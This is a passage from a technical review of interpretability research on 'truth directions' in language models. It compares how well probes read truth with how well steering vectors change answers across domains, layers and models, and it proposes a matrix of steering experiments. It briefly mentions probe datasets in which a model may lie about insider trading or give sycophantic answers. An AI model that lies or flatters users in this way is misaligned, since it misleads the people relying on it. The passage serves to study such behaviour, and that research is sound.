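|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 45.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 | 53.7 | 100 |
| 4 | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 | 43.1 | 98.6 |
| 5 | 65.3 | 100 | 100 | 27.1 | 97.3 |

In the three larger models, almost any direction in a five-dimensional cone was enough to switch nearly every answer. The average divergence on unrelated instructions was small, at 0.026 to 0.045, partly because the search penalizes side effects and Yu and colleagues discarded cones containing a vector with a divergence above 0.1.

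These results are evidence against treating a successful steering experiment as identifying *the* truth direction. If five directions at right angles all switch the answers, succeeding with one of them can't show that the model represents truth along it. The vectors also come from a search for effects on the output, so Makelov and colleagues' warning about dormant components applies to them.

A five-dimensional cone can exist even when the output depends on only one dimension, so it doesn't show that the model has five separate truth signals. Suppose the output depends on the activation only through its position along a single direction *g* = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5. Each of the five coordinate axes has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with *g*. A push along any axis therefore raises the output, although it has to be about 2.2 times as long as a push along *g* to have the same effect. Every direction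 in the cone of the five axes has a cosine of at least 0.45 with *g*, so a push along any of them also raises the output.

Removing a direction can work in much the same way. If the activations have a large average component along a vector, removing that component subtracts nearly the same amount from every statement's activations, whether the statement is true or false. The switching rate counts only correct answers that become wrong, and the removal loss trains specifically for "No" on true statements, so a general shift toward "No" would score well on both. Yu and colleagues mention that steered models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein" when they were not restricted to two answers. The vectors therefore affect something more abstract than two English words, but it could be the model's inclination to affirm or deny rather than its judgment of truth.

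Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the mean difference. In Gemma 9B, the first vector of each cone with two or more dimensions had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the mean difference, and the other vectors had cosines of a few billionths. They conclude that these other vectors encode additional structure. But cosines this small are much more likely to result from the procedure forcing the vectors to be at right angles to the mean difference, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.01 or 0.02. The high switching rates still show that directions unrelated to the mean difference can change answers, but they don't show that the right angles come from the model itself.

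In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a learned direction changed the error rate on 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions by 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points in six models. In one of them, Qwen2-7B, random directions and directions at right angles to the learned one changed it by less than one point. The paper argues that this shows the learned direction contributes to the model's answers, but not how many dimensions the mechanism occupies. It uses distributed alignment search to bound that number and finds that the causal effect fits in five dimensions or fewer.

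Different directions in a cone might work equally well in one subject but not in another. Yu and colleagues do not report learning a cone from statements about cities and testing it on statements about animals or chemical symbols. When they say that cones generalize across architectures, they mean that the search for a cone succeeds separately in both model families.

### Steering after a passage or a conversation

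Adarsh and colleagues measured how a relevant passage changes a statement's truth vector in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They wrote two versions of a prompt for each statement, one telling the model to support it and one telling the model to refute it, and counted the version that agreed with the facts as true. The truth vector is the activation at the end of the true version minus the activation at the end of the false version. They calculated this vector with and without the passage, then compared the two vectors' directions and lengths.

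Whether a statement is true does not affect this comparison. The vector is "support" minus "refute" for a true statement and "refute" minus "support" for a false one. Swapping the true/false label therefore reverses the vector both with and without the passage, which leaves the angle between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths unchanged. The rotation measured is that of the difference between supporting and refuting a statement. It is evidence about truth only to the extent that the model represents support for a claim and the truth of the claim in the same way.

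The passage usually stretched the vector as well as rotating it. In the final layer, the vector's squared length with the passage was 0.85 to 1.34 times its squared length without it across models and datasets, a change in length of roughly −8% to +16%. This ratio peaked in the middle layers, almost always above 1. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with it. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a contradicting passage rotated the vector about 22 degrees more than a string of random characters did.

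Adding a truth vector learned without context should have less effect when a passage rotates the model's own truth vector. If the rotation is 60 degrees, only half of the added vector lies along the new direction. A change in length matters less. If the passage makes the model's vector 16% longer, the share of the gap between false and true that a fixed addition closes falls by about 14%. However, Adarsh and colleagues found only weak correlations between the rotation and the change in the model's probabilities for "True" and "False", so rotation is a poor predictor of the model's behavior here.

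They also tested steering directly. For each dataset, they calculated a mean difference from 80% of the statements and applied it to the other 20%, with and without passages, at various layers and strengths. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that switched at the best setting, as a range across eight datasets.

| Model | Without a passage | With a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71–100 | 100 |
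| Mistral Nemo 12B | 98–100 | 100 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3 4B | 45–100 | 11–100 |

Qwen was the exception. Steering switched all of its answers when passages agreed with the model's prior knowledge, but only 11% when passages contradicted it. Stronger steering might have switched more, because Qwen's best strength was 50 in 14 of 16 cases, the highest value reported for any model. Strengths of 5 to 15 were enough for Llama and SmolLM.

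High switching rates on these datasets do not show that a truth direction transfers, because each steering vector was tested on statements from the dataset it was learned from. A political vector steered political claims, and a vector from film plots steered claims about films. Every prompt also instructed the model which side to take, so a switch means that steering overrode an instruction, which is different from changing a judgment about what is true. To test whether rotation hinders steering, researchers would have to learn a vector from bare statements and apply it to the same kind of statement after a passage.

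Conversations can change the effect of steering more drastically. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma 3 at different points in a conversation, before it answered. In some conversations, the effect of the same intervention on the model's behavior reversed from one point to another. The model's answers also changed as the conversation went on. It answered 77.8% of the questions about chakras correctly in an empty context, but none after a mystical conversation about chakras. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

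Lampinen and colleagues probed the activation at the answer itself but steered at earlier tokens, which they say play a different role. The reversal under steering is therefore not a direct test of the factuality direction that changed sign in their probing experiments. It does show that, in the same model, the same steering vector can have the intended effect at the start of a conversation and the opposite effect later.

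## Domain-general and domain-specific directions compared as interventions

Ying and colleagues ran the most direct comparison so far of general and specific truth directions. They steered one model with a direction that classifies truth in all their training domains, and with directions that each do so in only one. The general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while most of the specific directions slightly strengthened it. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction purely by what it encodes, so a direction that classifies truth but doesn't affect the output still counts as one.

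### Extracting the two kinds of direction

Training one probe on all the domains together is enough to get a general direction. A specific direction is harder to find, because a probe trained on one domain usually picks up whatever signal that domain shares with others. To separate the two, Ying and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction from the activations. Their version, Stratified INLP, has two stages:

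1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove the component along its direction from every activation, and repeat. Each round gives another general direction, at right angles to the earlier ones.
2. Starting from the activations that remain, run INLP on each domain separately. Each round now gives a direction for that domain alone, at right angles to all the general directions.

Between the two stages, they also removed directions shared by only some domains, for example by the definitional, empirical and fictional statements. Without this step, a direction from the second stage could still classify several domains.

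In Llama 3.3 70B, the first domain-general direction classified every domain with an accuracy of at least 0.85. Its accuracy was lowest on logical statements and highest, at 1.00, on a test in which the model may lie about insider trading. Later domain-general directions also did well across domains. The domain-specific directions were accurate in their own domain and mostly near chance elsewhere.

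### Steering factual answers

For the steering test, Ying and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 questions from a verified version of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, taken from another question. They then measured

diff = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(wrong answer | question)

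with and without steering. A positive change in this difference means that steering strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer.

They steered by adding −2 times a direction to the output bias of layer 15's feed-forward block. This bias is a constant that the block adds to its output at every token. The output goes into the residual stream, so this is ordinary steering with the same vector at every token of the question and the answer.

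Some vectors might make certain names more likely whatever the question. Because the wrong answers come from other questions, those names would appear about as often among the wrong answers as among the correct ones, and this effect would roughly cancel out in the average. A clear change in the average therefore suggests that steering altered how the model matches answers to questions.

The test is also fairly easy. The model preferred the wrong answer on only about a tenth of the questions, probably in part because the wrong answer is a random name and often implausible. A question about a chemist might have a footballer as its wrong answer. Some of the measured preference could therefore reflect whether an answer fits the topic rather than whether it is true.

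The table gives the average change in the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one. The factors are *e* raised to that change and show how much steering multiplied the odds.

| Directions | Change, all questions | Factor | Change, most confident tenth | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific (average) | +0.05 | 1.05 | about +0.10 | 1.11 |
| Domain-general | −0.07 | 0.93 | about −0.11 | 0.90 |

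These effects are small. Suppose the correct answer starts out twice as likely as the wrong one, with 66.7% of their combined probability. An average specific direction raises that share to 67.8%, and the general direction lowers it to 65.1%.

Steering had the largest effect on questions where the model already strongly preferred the correct answer, and almost no effect where it preferred the wrong one. Ying and colleagues conclude that domain-specific directions reinforce what the model already knows and do not correct its mistakes. They list as a limitation that the interventions adjust confidence but do not reliably change answers.

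The effective domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely and left the correct answer's probability about the same. The general direction made both answers more likely, but raised the wrong answer's probability by more.

### Could sycophancy explain the reversal?

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction failed because it mixes a factual signal with one related to sycophancy. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, so the sycophancy signal could do harm there. In support, they report that the sycophancy-specific direction lowered the preference for correct answers even more than the general direction did.

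A two-dimensional example shows how this could work. Suppose truth shifts activations by (1, 0) in factual statements and by (0, 1) in the sycophancy set, with equal and uncorrelated noise. A joint probe with equal weights finds the general direction (1, 1)/√2. Removing that direction leaves only one dimension, along which the second stage finds (1, −1)/√2 for factual statements and the opposite direction, (−1, 1)/√2, for sycophancy.

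The effect of a unit step depends on the gradient of the factual test's output, as the table shows for two hypothetical gradients.

| Gradient | General direction | Specific factual direction | Specific sycophancy direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2): the sycophancy signal does harm | −0.71 | +2.12 | −2.12 |
| (1, 0): the sycophancy signal has no effect | +0.71 | +0.71 | −0.71 |

With the gradient (1, −2), the example reproduces the signs in the experiment, and the specific sycophancy direction does more harm than the general one, so the explanation is coherent. But the specific direction also does harm with the gradient (1, 0), where the original sycophancy signal has no effect, because removing the general direction left the specific direction pointing partly away from factual truth. The harm it did in the experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a sycophancy signal spoiled the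 general direction.

The example exaggerates this problem by using just two domains. Each specific direction in it ranks true and false items in the other domain backwards, whereas most specific directions in the real data were near chance in other domains. A better test would be to leave the sycophancy set out of the first stage and steer with the resulting direction. If the explanation is right, that direction should improve the model's preference for correct answers.

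### Could the general direction be a mixture of specific ones?

Ying and colleagues also suggest that a general direction may be a weighted sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

This can't be true of the specific directions they steered with. The second stage begins by removing the general direction, so the specific directions are all at right angles to it, and a nonzero vector can't be a sum of vectors at right angles to it. The explanation would have to refer to the domains' original directions, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the example, which they didn't steer with in this experiment.

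Even for the original directions, mixing helpful parts should not produce a harmful direction. To first order, the effect of adding directions together is the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a general direction is an equal mix of 14 specific directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, rescaled to length 1. If each specific direction has an effect of +0.05, the mixture has an effect of 0.05 × √14, or about +0.19. If only one of them has any effect, the mixture's effect is 0.05/√14, or about +0.013. Mixing can therefore make steering stronger or weaker, but it can explain the negative result only if some part is harmful, such as the proposed sycophancy signal, or if the push is large enough for the first-order approximation to fail.

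The classification results are also evidence against the simplest mixture, in which each domain has one direction of its own and the noise is equal in all directions. In the two-domain example, the only direction left after removing (1, 1) classifies one domain correctly and reverses the other, so a second joint probe would have to fail in at least one domain. Ying and colleagues found several successive joint directions that performed well in all domains, so the domains must either share some signal or each have several readable directions.

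### Explanations that do not involve a faulty direction

The test might give a negative result even if the general direction works as a truth direction. The experiment adds the same vector whichever answer follows, so the vector could make both answers seem truer. Suppose the probability that the model accepts an answer is a logistic function of the answer's truth score, and the correct and wrong answers score 2 and 1. Adding 1 to both scores raises the correct answer's probability from 0.88 to 0.95 and the wrong answer's from 0.73 to 0.88. The wrong answer gains more because it has more room to rise, and the log-odds between them fall by 0.11. This matches the pattern that Ying and colleagues found for the general direction. Real models may not work this way, but a test with TRUE/FALSE verdicts would show whether the same vector makes statements seem truer.

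Steering could have a similar effect by disturbing the model's predictions in general. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 10%, the wrong one 1%, and a third answer 89%. If steering flattens these probabilities slightly, by raising each to the power 0.97 and rescaling them to add up to 1, the correct answer rises to 10.6% and the wrong one to 1.13%. The log-odds between them fall by 0.07, the same as the average in the experiment, without any change specific to truth. Flattening also has little effect when the two answers start out almost equally likely, and more when the model strongly prefers one.

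Steering with random directions of the same length would help to test this explanation, but Ying and colleagues do not describe such a control for the SimpleQA experiment. Random directions can also correct wrong answers. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" on questions that the models had answered wrongly but could answer correctly in other samples. The intended direction corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these answers in the three models, while a random direction with the same side effect corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These percentages come from only 33 to 71 questions per model.

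The push on SimpleQA may have been large enough to cause such a disturbance. If the directions have length 1, a push of 2 is about a fifth of a typical activation's length near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. For the same model, Sadeghi and Becker set their limit on side effects using a push of a tenth of the activation's length. Ying and colleagues don't report whether their pushes had side effects on unrelated text, so the general direction may have disturbed the model more than the specific ones did.

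### The sign of the push and the number of directions

Because α was −2, the experiment moved activations against each direction, which pushes them toward truth only if the directions point from true to false. Ying and colleagues call lying responses "positive" in the sycophancy set, which is consistent with that orientation, but they seem to use "positive" for true claims in the sets of plain statements. The data sets probably share one convention in practice, because probes trained on plain statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in two base models, and reversing the labels of one set would have made it 0.26.

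If the directions point toward truth instead, the general direction would be working as intended, because pushing against it weakened the preference for correct answers, and most of the specific directions would be having the reverse of the intended effect. The released code should show which convention applies. A run with α = +2 would be a useful check either way, since small effects should change sign when the push is reversed.

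The number of directions also varies within the paper. The method description lists five directions shared by all domains, then three and six shared by smaller groups, and four for each single domain. The appendix charts show a different sequence, with five, three, four and ten shared directions, and another caption gives the total as 21 instead of 22. For the steering experiment, the paper describes 14 specific directions and one general direction, but also reports running the procedure with ten general and five specific ones. The last two figures may be numbers of INLP rounds, with only one direction from each run used for steering. The counts matter because a specific direction can capture only what the earlier rounds did not remove.

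On that reading, the study compares 14 specific directions with a single general one. At least one specific direction, the one for sycophancy, did more harm than the general direction, so the general result lies within the range of the specific ones. The other 13 specific directions must have averaged about +0.06 or more. Testing a second general direction, taken from a later round or from a different mix of training data, would show whether general directions tend to have a negative effect or only this one does.

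The label "domain-specific" describes only how these directions classify. Most of them improved answers on SimpleQA, although none came from it. They may steer there despite classifying poorly, or they may classify well there and be less specific than the label implies. The experiment did not compare directions from a matching domain with directions from a different one, so it gives little support to the conclusion that reliable steering requires directions specific to the domain.

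### Why several INLP directions do not mean several truth variables

Ying and colleagues take the success of several orthogonal directions as evidence that many truth directions coexist. This is correct if a truth direction is any direction that classifies truth, but the model may still have only one truth variable, because a single variable can produce a whole series of INLP directions.

For Gaussian classes, the best linear classifier is the discriminant direction, *w* = Σ⁻¹δ. After INLP removes *w*, what remains of the mean difference δ is

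δ − (*w*·δ / |*w*|²) *w*.

This is zero only if *w* and δ lie along the same line. Otherwise some truth signal remains, and the next round finds another direction.

For example, suppose true statements differ from false ones by an average shift of (6, 6, 6), and the three coordinates have independent noise with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3. This example has only one truth variable. The table shows the directions that INLP finds if each round uses the best linear classifier. The last column gives the effect of a unit step along each direction if the later layers use only the first coordinate.

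| Round | Direction | AUROC | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.965, 0.241, 0.107) | 1.000 | +0.965 |
| 2 | (−0.263, 0.851, 0.454) | 0.978 | −0.263 |
| 3 | (0.018, −0.466, 0.885) | 0.745 | +0.018 |

All three directions classify truth, the second very well, but their effects on the output are very different, and one is reversed. Different steering effects therefore don't show that INLP directions belong to different variables, since the effects can differ merely because INLP found the directions in different rounds. In the SimpleQA experiment, the general direction came from the first stage and the specific ones from the second, so differences in their effects could be due to generality or to the order of extraction.

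Another experiment is better evidence that truth has more than one dimension. Ying and colleagues removed the truth signal of one domain at a time with LEACE, an erasure method that makes the average true and false activations equal. Probes trained on the erased domain fell to chance, but probes trained on any other domain still classified their own domain almost perfectly. If the mean differences of all the domains lay along the same line, erasing one domain's signal would have erased the others too.

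The parts that differ between domains might still be small. A probe can classify perfectly from a tiny shift if there is little noise in that direction, but a shift that small might have little effect on the later layers.

After erasure, probes also transferred to some domains and failed on others. To summarize this pattern, Ying and colleagues fitted a model that divides the truth signal among all possible groups of domains, with a penalty that favors using few groups. It assigned the most signal to groups of three to six domains. If most of the signal is shared by groups of this size, comparing one fully general direction with many fully specific ones leaves out the most promising candidates for steering. The model describes only how well probes classify, so it can't be used to predict how well directions of intermediate generality would steer.

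### A matrix of steering effects

To test whether a truth direction is causally general, researchers need to learn directions from many domains and steer the model with each one across many domains. The results would form a matrix with a row for each source domain, a column for each target domain, and the steering effect in each cell. A matching matrix would give each direction's AUROC on each target domain, using the same model and layer.

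Existing truth experiments fill only small parts of such a matrix. The SimpleQA experiment fills one column, and the Spanish-translation experiment fills another. Adarsh and colleagues tested each vector on the dataset it came from, which fills only the diagonal. These results can't be combined into one matrix because the models, push sizes and measures of success differ across the experiments.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built matrices of this kind for a different behavior. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors it, and steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. One matrix crossed four kinds of hint, and another three question sets.

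The effect of a transferred vector depended mainly on the target. Across three models, it correlated strongly with the effect of the target's own vector (0.87 for hints and 0.97 for question sets), but only weakly with how well the transferred vector worked on its source (0.11 and 0.22). In Qwen3.5-9B, vectors from two question sets where steering had almost no effect still worked on the third.

Part of this correlation comes from shared noise, because Nguyen and colleagues measured both effects on the same questions and against the same unsteered answers. When they measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. After a correction for the noise in these smaller samples, both were consistent with a perfect correlation, although the estimate for the hints was imprecise. They also chose a different layer for each setting, which may explain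 some of the differences between targets.

If truth behaved like this, a weak result on one test set could be due more to the test set than to the direction. The SimpleQA experiment differs in that directions from different sources had effects of opposite sign on the same target. But with only one target, the experiment cannot show whether the general direction would do better elsewhere. The following patterns in a full matrix would distinguish the main possibilities.

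| Pattern of steering effects | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Positive in every cell | A direction from any tested domain works in all of them |
| Positive only on the diagonal | Each domain needs its own direction |
| Similar within each column, different between columns | The target matters more than the source of the direction |
| Large where AUROC is high, small where it is low | Classifier transfer predicts steering transfer |
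| Unrelated to AUROC | Classifier transfer is a poor guide to steering transfer |

In the hint experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found no relation between a probe's AUROC and the steering effect across the four kinds of hint. They measured both within each setting, so this does not test whether a direction that classifies well in a new domain also steers well there. For truth, researchers could compare classification and steering results across pairs of different training and test domains, after subtracting the averages for each training domain and each test domain. Otherwise, a domain where truth is easy to read and answers are easy to change could create a correlation.

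The matrix would also need rows for general directions, such as one from a probe trained on all domains and one from a probe trained on all domains except the target. A row of random directions would show how much of each effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Every direction should affect unrelated text by the same amount, and each cell should include results for pushing both toward and away from truth.

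Researchers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as success in each domain. In the sycophancy set, the model should return to the answer it gave before the user stated an opinion. In the expectation-inverted set, where the user asks for dishonesty, a push toward literal truth and a push toward what is labeled honest should have opposite effects. A single direction can't succeed by both standards, so the matrix should report results for each standard separately. Researchers should also use separate matrices for TRUE/FALSE verdicts and choices between answers.

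The experiment would take little compute. Ying and colleagues studied seven main domains. With 200 statements per domain, and one push toward "true" and one toward "false" for each statement, filling the 49 cells with verdicts would take 19,600 short runs of the model for each choice of layer and push size.

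## The best reading direction and the best steering direction for truth

Even within one domain, the best direction for reading truth may not be the best for steering. Researchers have compared these directions most closely on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods.

### Steering the heads with the best probes

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed an early method for steering a model toward truthful answers, which later studies use as a baseline. They started from the finding that linear probes on LLaMA-7B classified answers to TruthfulQA questions as true or false about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions itself. This gap is partly an artifact, because a probe can get about half its cases right by guessing, while a model writing its own answer can't. Li and colleagues took the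 gap as a sign that the model holds information it doesn't use when it answers.

Li and colleagues' method works on attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. They fitted a linear probe to each head's output at the last token of a question and its answer. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best, in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes. As the model wrote its answer, they added the vector ασ*θ* to each of these heads' outputs, where *θ* is a truth direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along *θ*, and α is a strength they tuned.

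On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. A model can also raise that share by answering "I have no comment" to everything, so the benchmark's main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

Li and colleagues tried both the probe's weights and the mean difference as *θ*, and the mean difference steered better. But the length of each push depends on σ, which measures how much activations vary along the direction. A probe's direction cancels noise, so activations vary less along it and the same α gives a shorter push. In the earlier two-coordinate example, with equal numbers of true and false statements, σ is 1.12 along the mean difference and 0.49 along the discriminant direction, so the push along the mean difference is more than twice as long. Tuning α separately for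 each direction removes this advantage, but then one push may disturb the model more than the other.

The method also improved results on three benchmarks with different kinds of data, though by less than on TruthfulQA.

It has often failed on newer models. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method for choosing heads. The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA questions for which each model gave the true answer a higher probability than any false answer.

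| Model | No steering | Inference-time intervention | Heads chosen by REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.4 | 35.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

Inference-time intervention helped three of the older models, made almost no difference to Llama 2 13B Chat, and hurt the three newest. Zhan and colleagues suspect that it hurt the newest models because they use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computation.

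REAL also steers with mean differences, so the improvement comes from which heads it steers and how strongly it steers each one. In Llama 2 7B Chat, steering only the head with the most accurate linear probe lowered the score from 28.5% to 27.3%, while steering only REAL's top head raised it to 30.9%. REAL ranks heads by how well a nonlinear classifier separates truthful from untruthful answers, so its choice of heads also depends on reading. The comparison therefore suggests only that a head's linear probe accuracy is a weak guide to where steering will help.

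Zhan and colleagues also chose heads on TruthfulQA and tested them on two unrelated tasks. CLUTRR asks a model to infer family relations from short stories, and MQuAKE asks questions that chain several facts together. In Llama 2 7B Chat, inference-time intervention raised the share of exactly correct answers from 38.0% to 47.0% on CLUTRR and from 21.0% to 30.4% on MQuAKE. These gains are evidence of transfer well beyond plain factual statements. However, a steered model can also produce more exact matches because it answers more directly, and Zhan and colleagues report no random-direction control for these tasks.

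### From the discriminant to the mean difference

Comparing a probe with the mean difference tests only two directions. Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions that runs from one to the other, and they compared them at an equal side effect. Each direction is proportional to

(Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹δ,

where Σ is the within-class covariance, δ is the mean difference, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a number that selects a member of the family. If λ is 0, this is the discriminant direction. If λ is very large, λ*I* swamps Σ and the result points along δ.

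In the two-coordinate example, λ = 1 gives the direction (1, −0.45). Its AUROC is 0.87, compared with 0.95 for the discriminant direction and 0.76 for the mean difference, the two ends of the family. If the output's gradient is (1, 1), a unit step raises the output by 0.50 along this direction, 0.074 along the discriminant direction, and 1 along the mean difference.

With real activations, Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions, so Σ had no inverse and they could not compute the discriminant direction itself. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because τ is about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and several thousand in Gemma 3 12B. At λ = τ, the covariance correction and the term that weakens it have equal weight.

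The researchers calculated the directions from half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other half. They measured reading by the AUROC on 2,938 answers that they had labeled true or false. They measured steering by the answer margin, which is the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one.

To equalize side effects, Sadeghi and Becker steered with each direction at six strengths and recorded the change in the margin and the Kullback–Leibler divergence on 200 neutral sentences. They interpolated to estimate each direction's effect at the same small divergence, between 0.0013 and 0.0020 depending on the model. Directions near the discriminant end disturbed neutral text less, so they could be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the mean difference. Even so, the table shows that the directions that read truth best steered less.

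| Model | AUROC of the best reader | Margin change, best reader | Margin change, mean difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.960 | +0.07 | +0.33 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.961 | +0.15 | +0.60 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.968 | +0.36 | +0.56 | 0.64 |

AUROC barely reflects this loss. In Llama, the best reading direction was at λ = τ. Moving to λ = 10τ lowered the AUROC by only 0.0065 but raised the steering effect from 21% to 74% of the mean difference's effect. Picking the direction with the highest AUROC would therefore lose more than two thirds of the available steering effect, in exchange for a gain in classification too small to matter in most applications.

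Gemma's mean difference is an extreme case of the opposite pattern. Its AUROC was only 0.596, not far above chance, yet it raised the margin almost as much as Qwen's mean difference did. Screening directions by how well they classify would have excluded it.

### How far the result holds

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model, for both truthfulness and sentiment in restaurant and business reviews, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each one, they found the range of directions that the data could not distinguish from the best reading direction, and did the same for steering. In 59 combinations, the steering range extended further toward the mean difference, and in 55 of these the two ranges did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer.

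Sadeghi and Becker varied the size of the permitted side effect from a quarter to four times the original divergence. At the main layer, the best steering direction remained closer to the mean difference than the direction at λ = τ was, in all six combinations of model and concept.

The best steering direction was often between the best reading direction and the mean difference. At the main layers, no intermediate direction steered truthfulness clearly better than the mean difference, but at layers 16 and 18 of Llama, an intermediate direction had 1.27 and 1.57 times the mean difference's effect, respectively. The evidence is therefore stronger for moving away from the best reading direction than for going all the way to the mean difference.

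In one control, the best reader (λ = τ) steered better than the mean difference, with 1.30 times its effect. This control removed the instruction from Gemma's steering prompt, a change that greatly weakened the mean difference's effect. The strongest directions in this control were at λ = 3τ to 10τ, still closer to the mean difference than the best reader is.

For sentiment, the best reading direction had 0.99 to 1.11 times the mean difference's steering effect in the main experiment. The two effects seem to be this close largely because the probe and the steering used different texts. The probe's input was up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the short prompt, the direction at λ = τ had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect.

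The results also apply more directly to directions computed with this formula than to trained probes. When there are more dimensions than examples, logistic regression tends toward the direction with the widest gap between the classes, which may not be the discriminant direction. Sadeghi and Becker do not report how many of the models' preferred answers changed.

Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results all come from TruthfulQA, which is the most important limit on what they show about causal generality. The best reading direction and the best steering direction can differ within this one domain, so it is unsafe to assume that they coincide across several. The results also don't show how well a direction near the mean difference would transfer to a new domain.

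### Layers where truth is readable but hard to change

Reading and steering differ even more in which layer works best than in which direction works best. For truthfulness, the table shows the best reader's AUROC at each depth, followed by the change in margin from steering with the mean difference.

| Depth in the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.946 / +0.455 | 0.932 / +0.269 | 0.927 / +0.246 |
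| 44% | 0.960 / +0.333 | 0.961 / +0.600 | 0.968 / +0.561 |
| 56% | 0.952 / +0.117 | 0.965 / +0.289 | 0.964 / +0.046 |
| 75% | 0.939 / +0.041 | 0.955 / +0.096 | 0.953 / +0.030 |
| 88% | 0.937 / +0.011 | 0.945 / +0.136 | 0.949 / +0.033 |

In Llama, the best reading direction classified truth almost equally well near the start and end of this range, but steering lost nearly all its effect. In Gemma, the steering effect dropped more suddenly, from 0.381 at layer 24 to 0.046 at layer 27, while the AUROC fell only from 0.971 to 0.964.

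Sadeghi and Becker set the permitted side effect separately for each layer, so the effects at different depths aren't strictly comparable. But in Llama, the permitted divergence was larger at layer 28 than at layer 14, so a stricter limit can't explain why steering was weaker at layer 28. Even the best direction they found at layer 28 raised the margin by only 0.053.

A likely reason is that the model has already used the truth information by then, and few layers remain to act on the change.

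Ying and colleagues might have found larger effects in their SimpleQA experiment if they had steered at an earlier layer. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 and found small effects. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep of the same model, the effect of steering with the mean difference peaked at 0.455 at layer 10, then fell to 0.333 by layer 14 and 0.194 by layer 16. However, the two experiments used different directions and questions.

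### Moving directions between models

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether reading and steering directions still work when transferred between models. They fitted one linear map from model A's activations to model B's on neutral text, and another from B's to A's, because different models use different coordinates.

The forward map from A to B converts a steering vector directly, because the vector is a change in the activation. A probe scores activations, so the researcher has to convert B's activations into A's coordinates and apply the probe there. Suppose B's activations match A's except that the first coordinate is twice as large. The steering vector (1, 1) in A then becomes (2, 1) in B, while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1).

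The effect of Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness on Llama and Qwen depended on how Sadeghi and Becker converted it. When they converted it as a steering vector, it had 62% of the effect of Llama's own mean difference and 69% of Qwen's. When they converted it as if it were a probe, it pushed the margin slightly the wrong way in both models.

Three models and two concepts gave 12 transfers. The transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the amount by which the target probe's AUROC exceeded 0.5. The mean-difference direction kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 transfers. For truthfulness alone, it kept 44% to 69%.

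The comparison somewhat favors probes because AUROC changes little near its maximum. In the transfer from Llama to Qwen, for example, the truthfulness probe kept 81% of its above-chance AUROC but about 65% of the separation between true and false answers, measured in standard deviations. Measured by this separation, probes kept a larger share in 9 of the 12 transfers, including all six for truthfulness.

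Nine of the 12 transfers were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. In most of these, steering kept between 50% and 80% of its effect, which fell between the thresholds for weak and strong sharing. The maps explained only 13% to 26% of the variance in activations on the TruthfulQA texts, so their poor fit may account for some of the lost steering effect. And because the transfers involve only three models, an oddity in one model affects many of them.

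Moving a direction to a new model is a different problem from applying it in a new domain, but the result is still a useful warning. Here too, steering transferred less well than one would predict from the direction's success at classification.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

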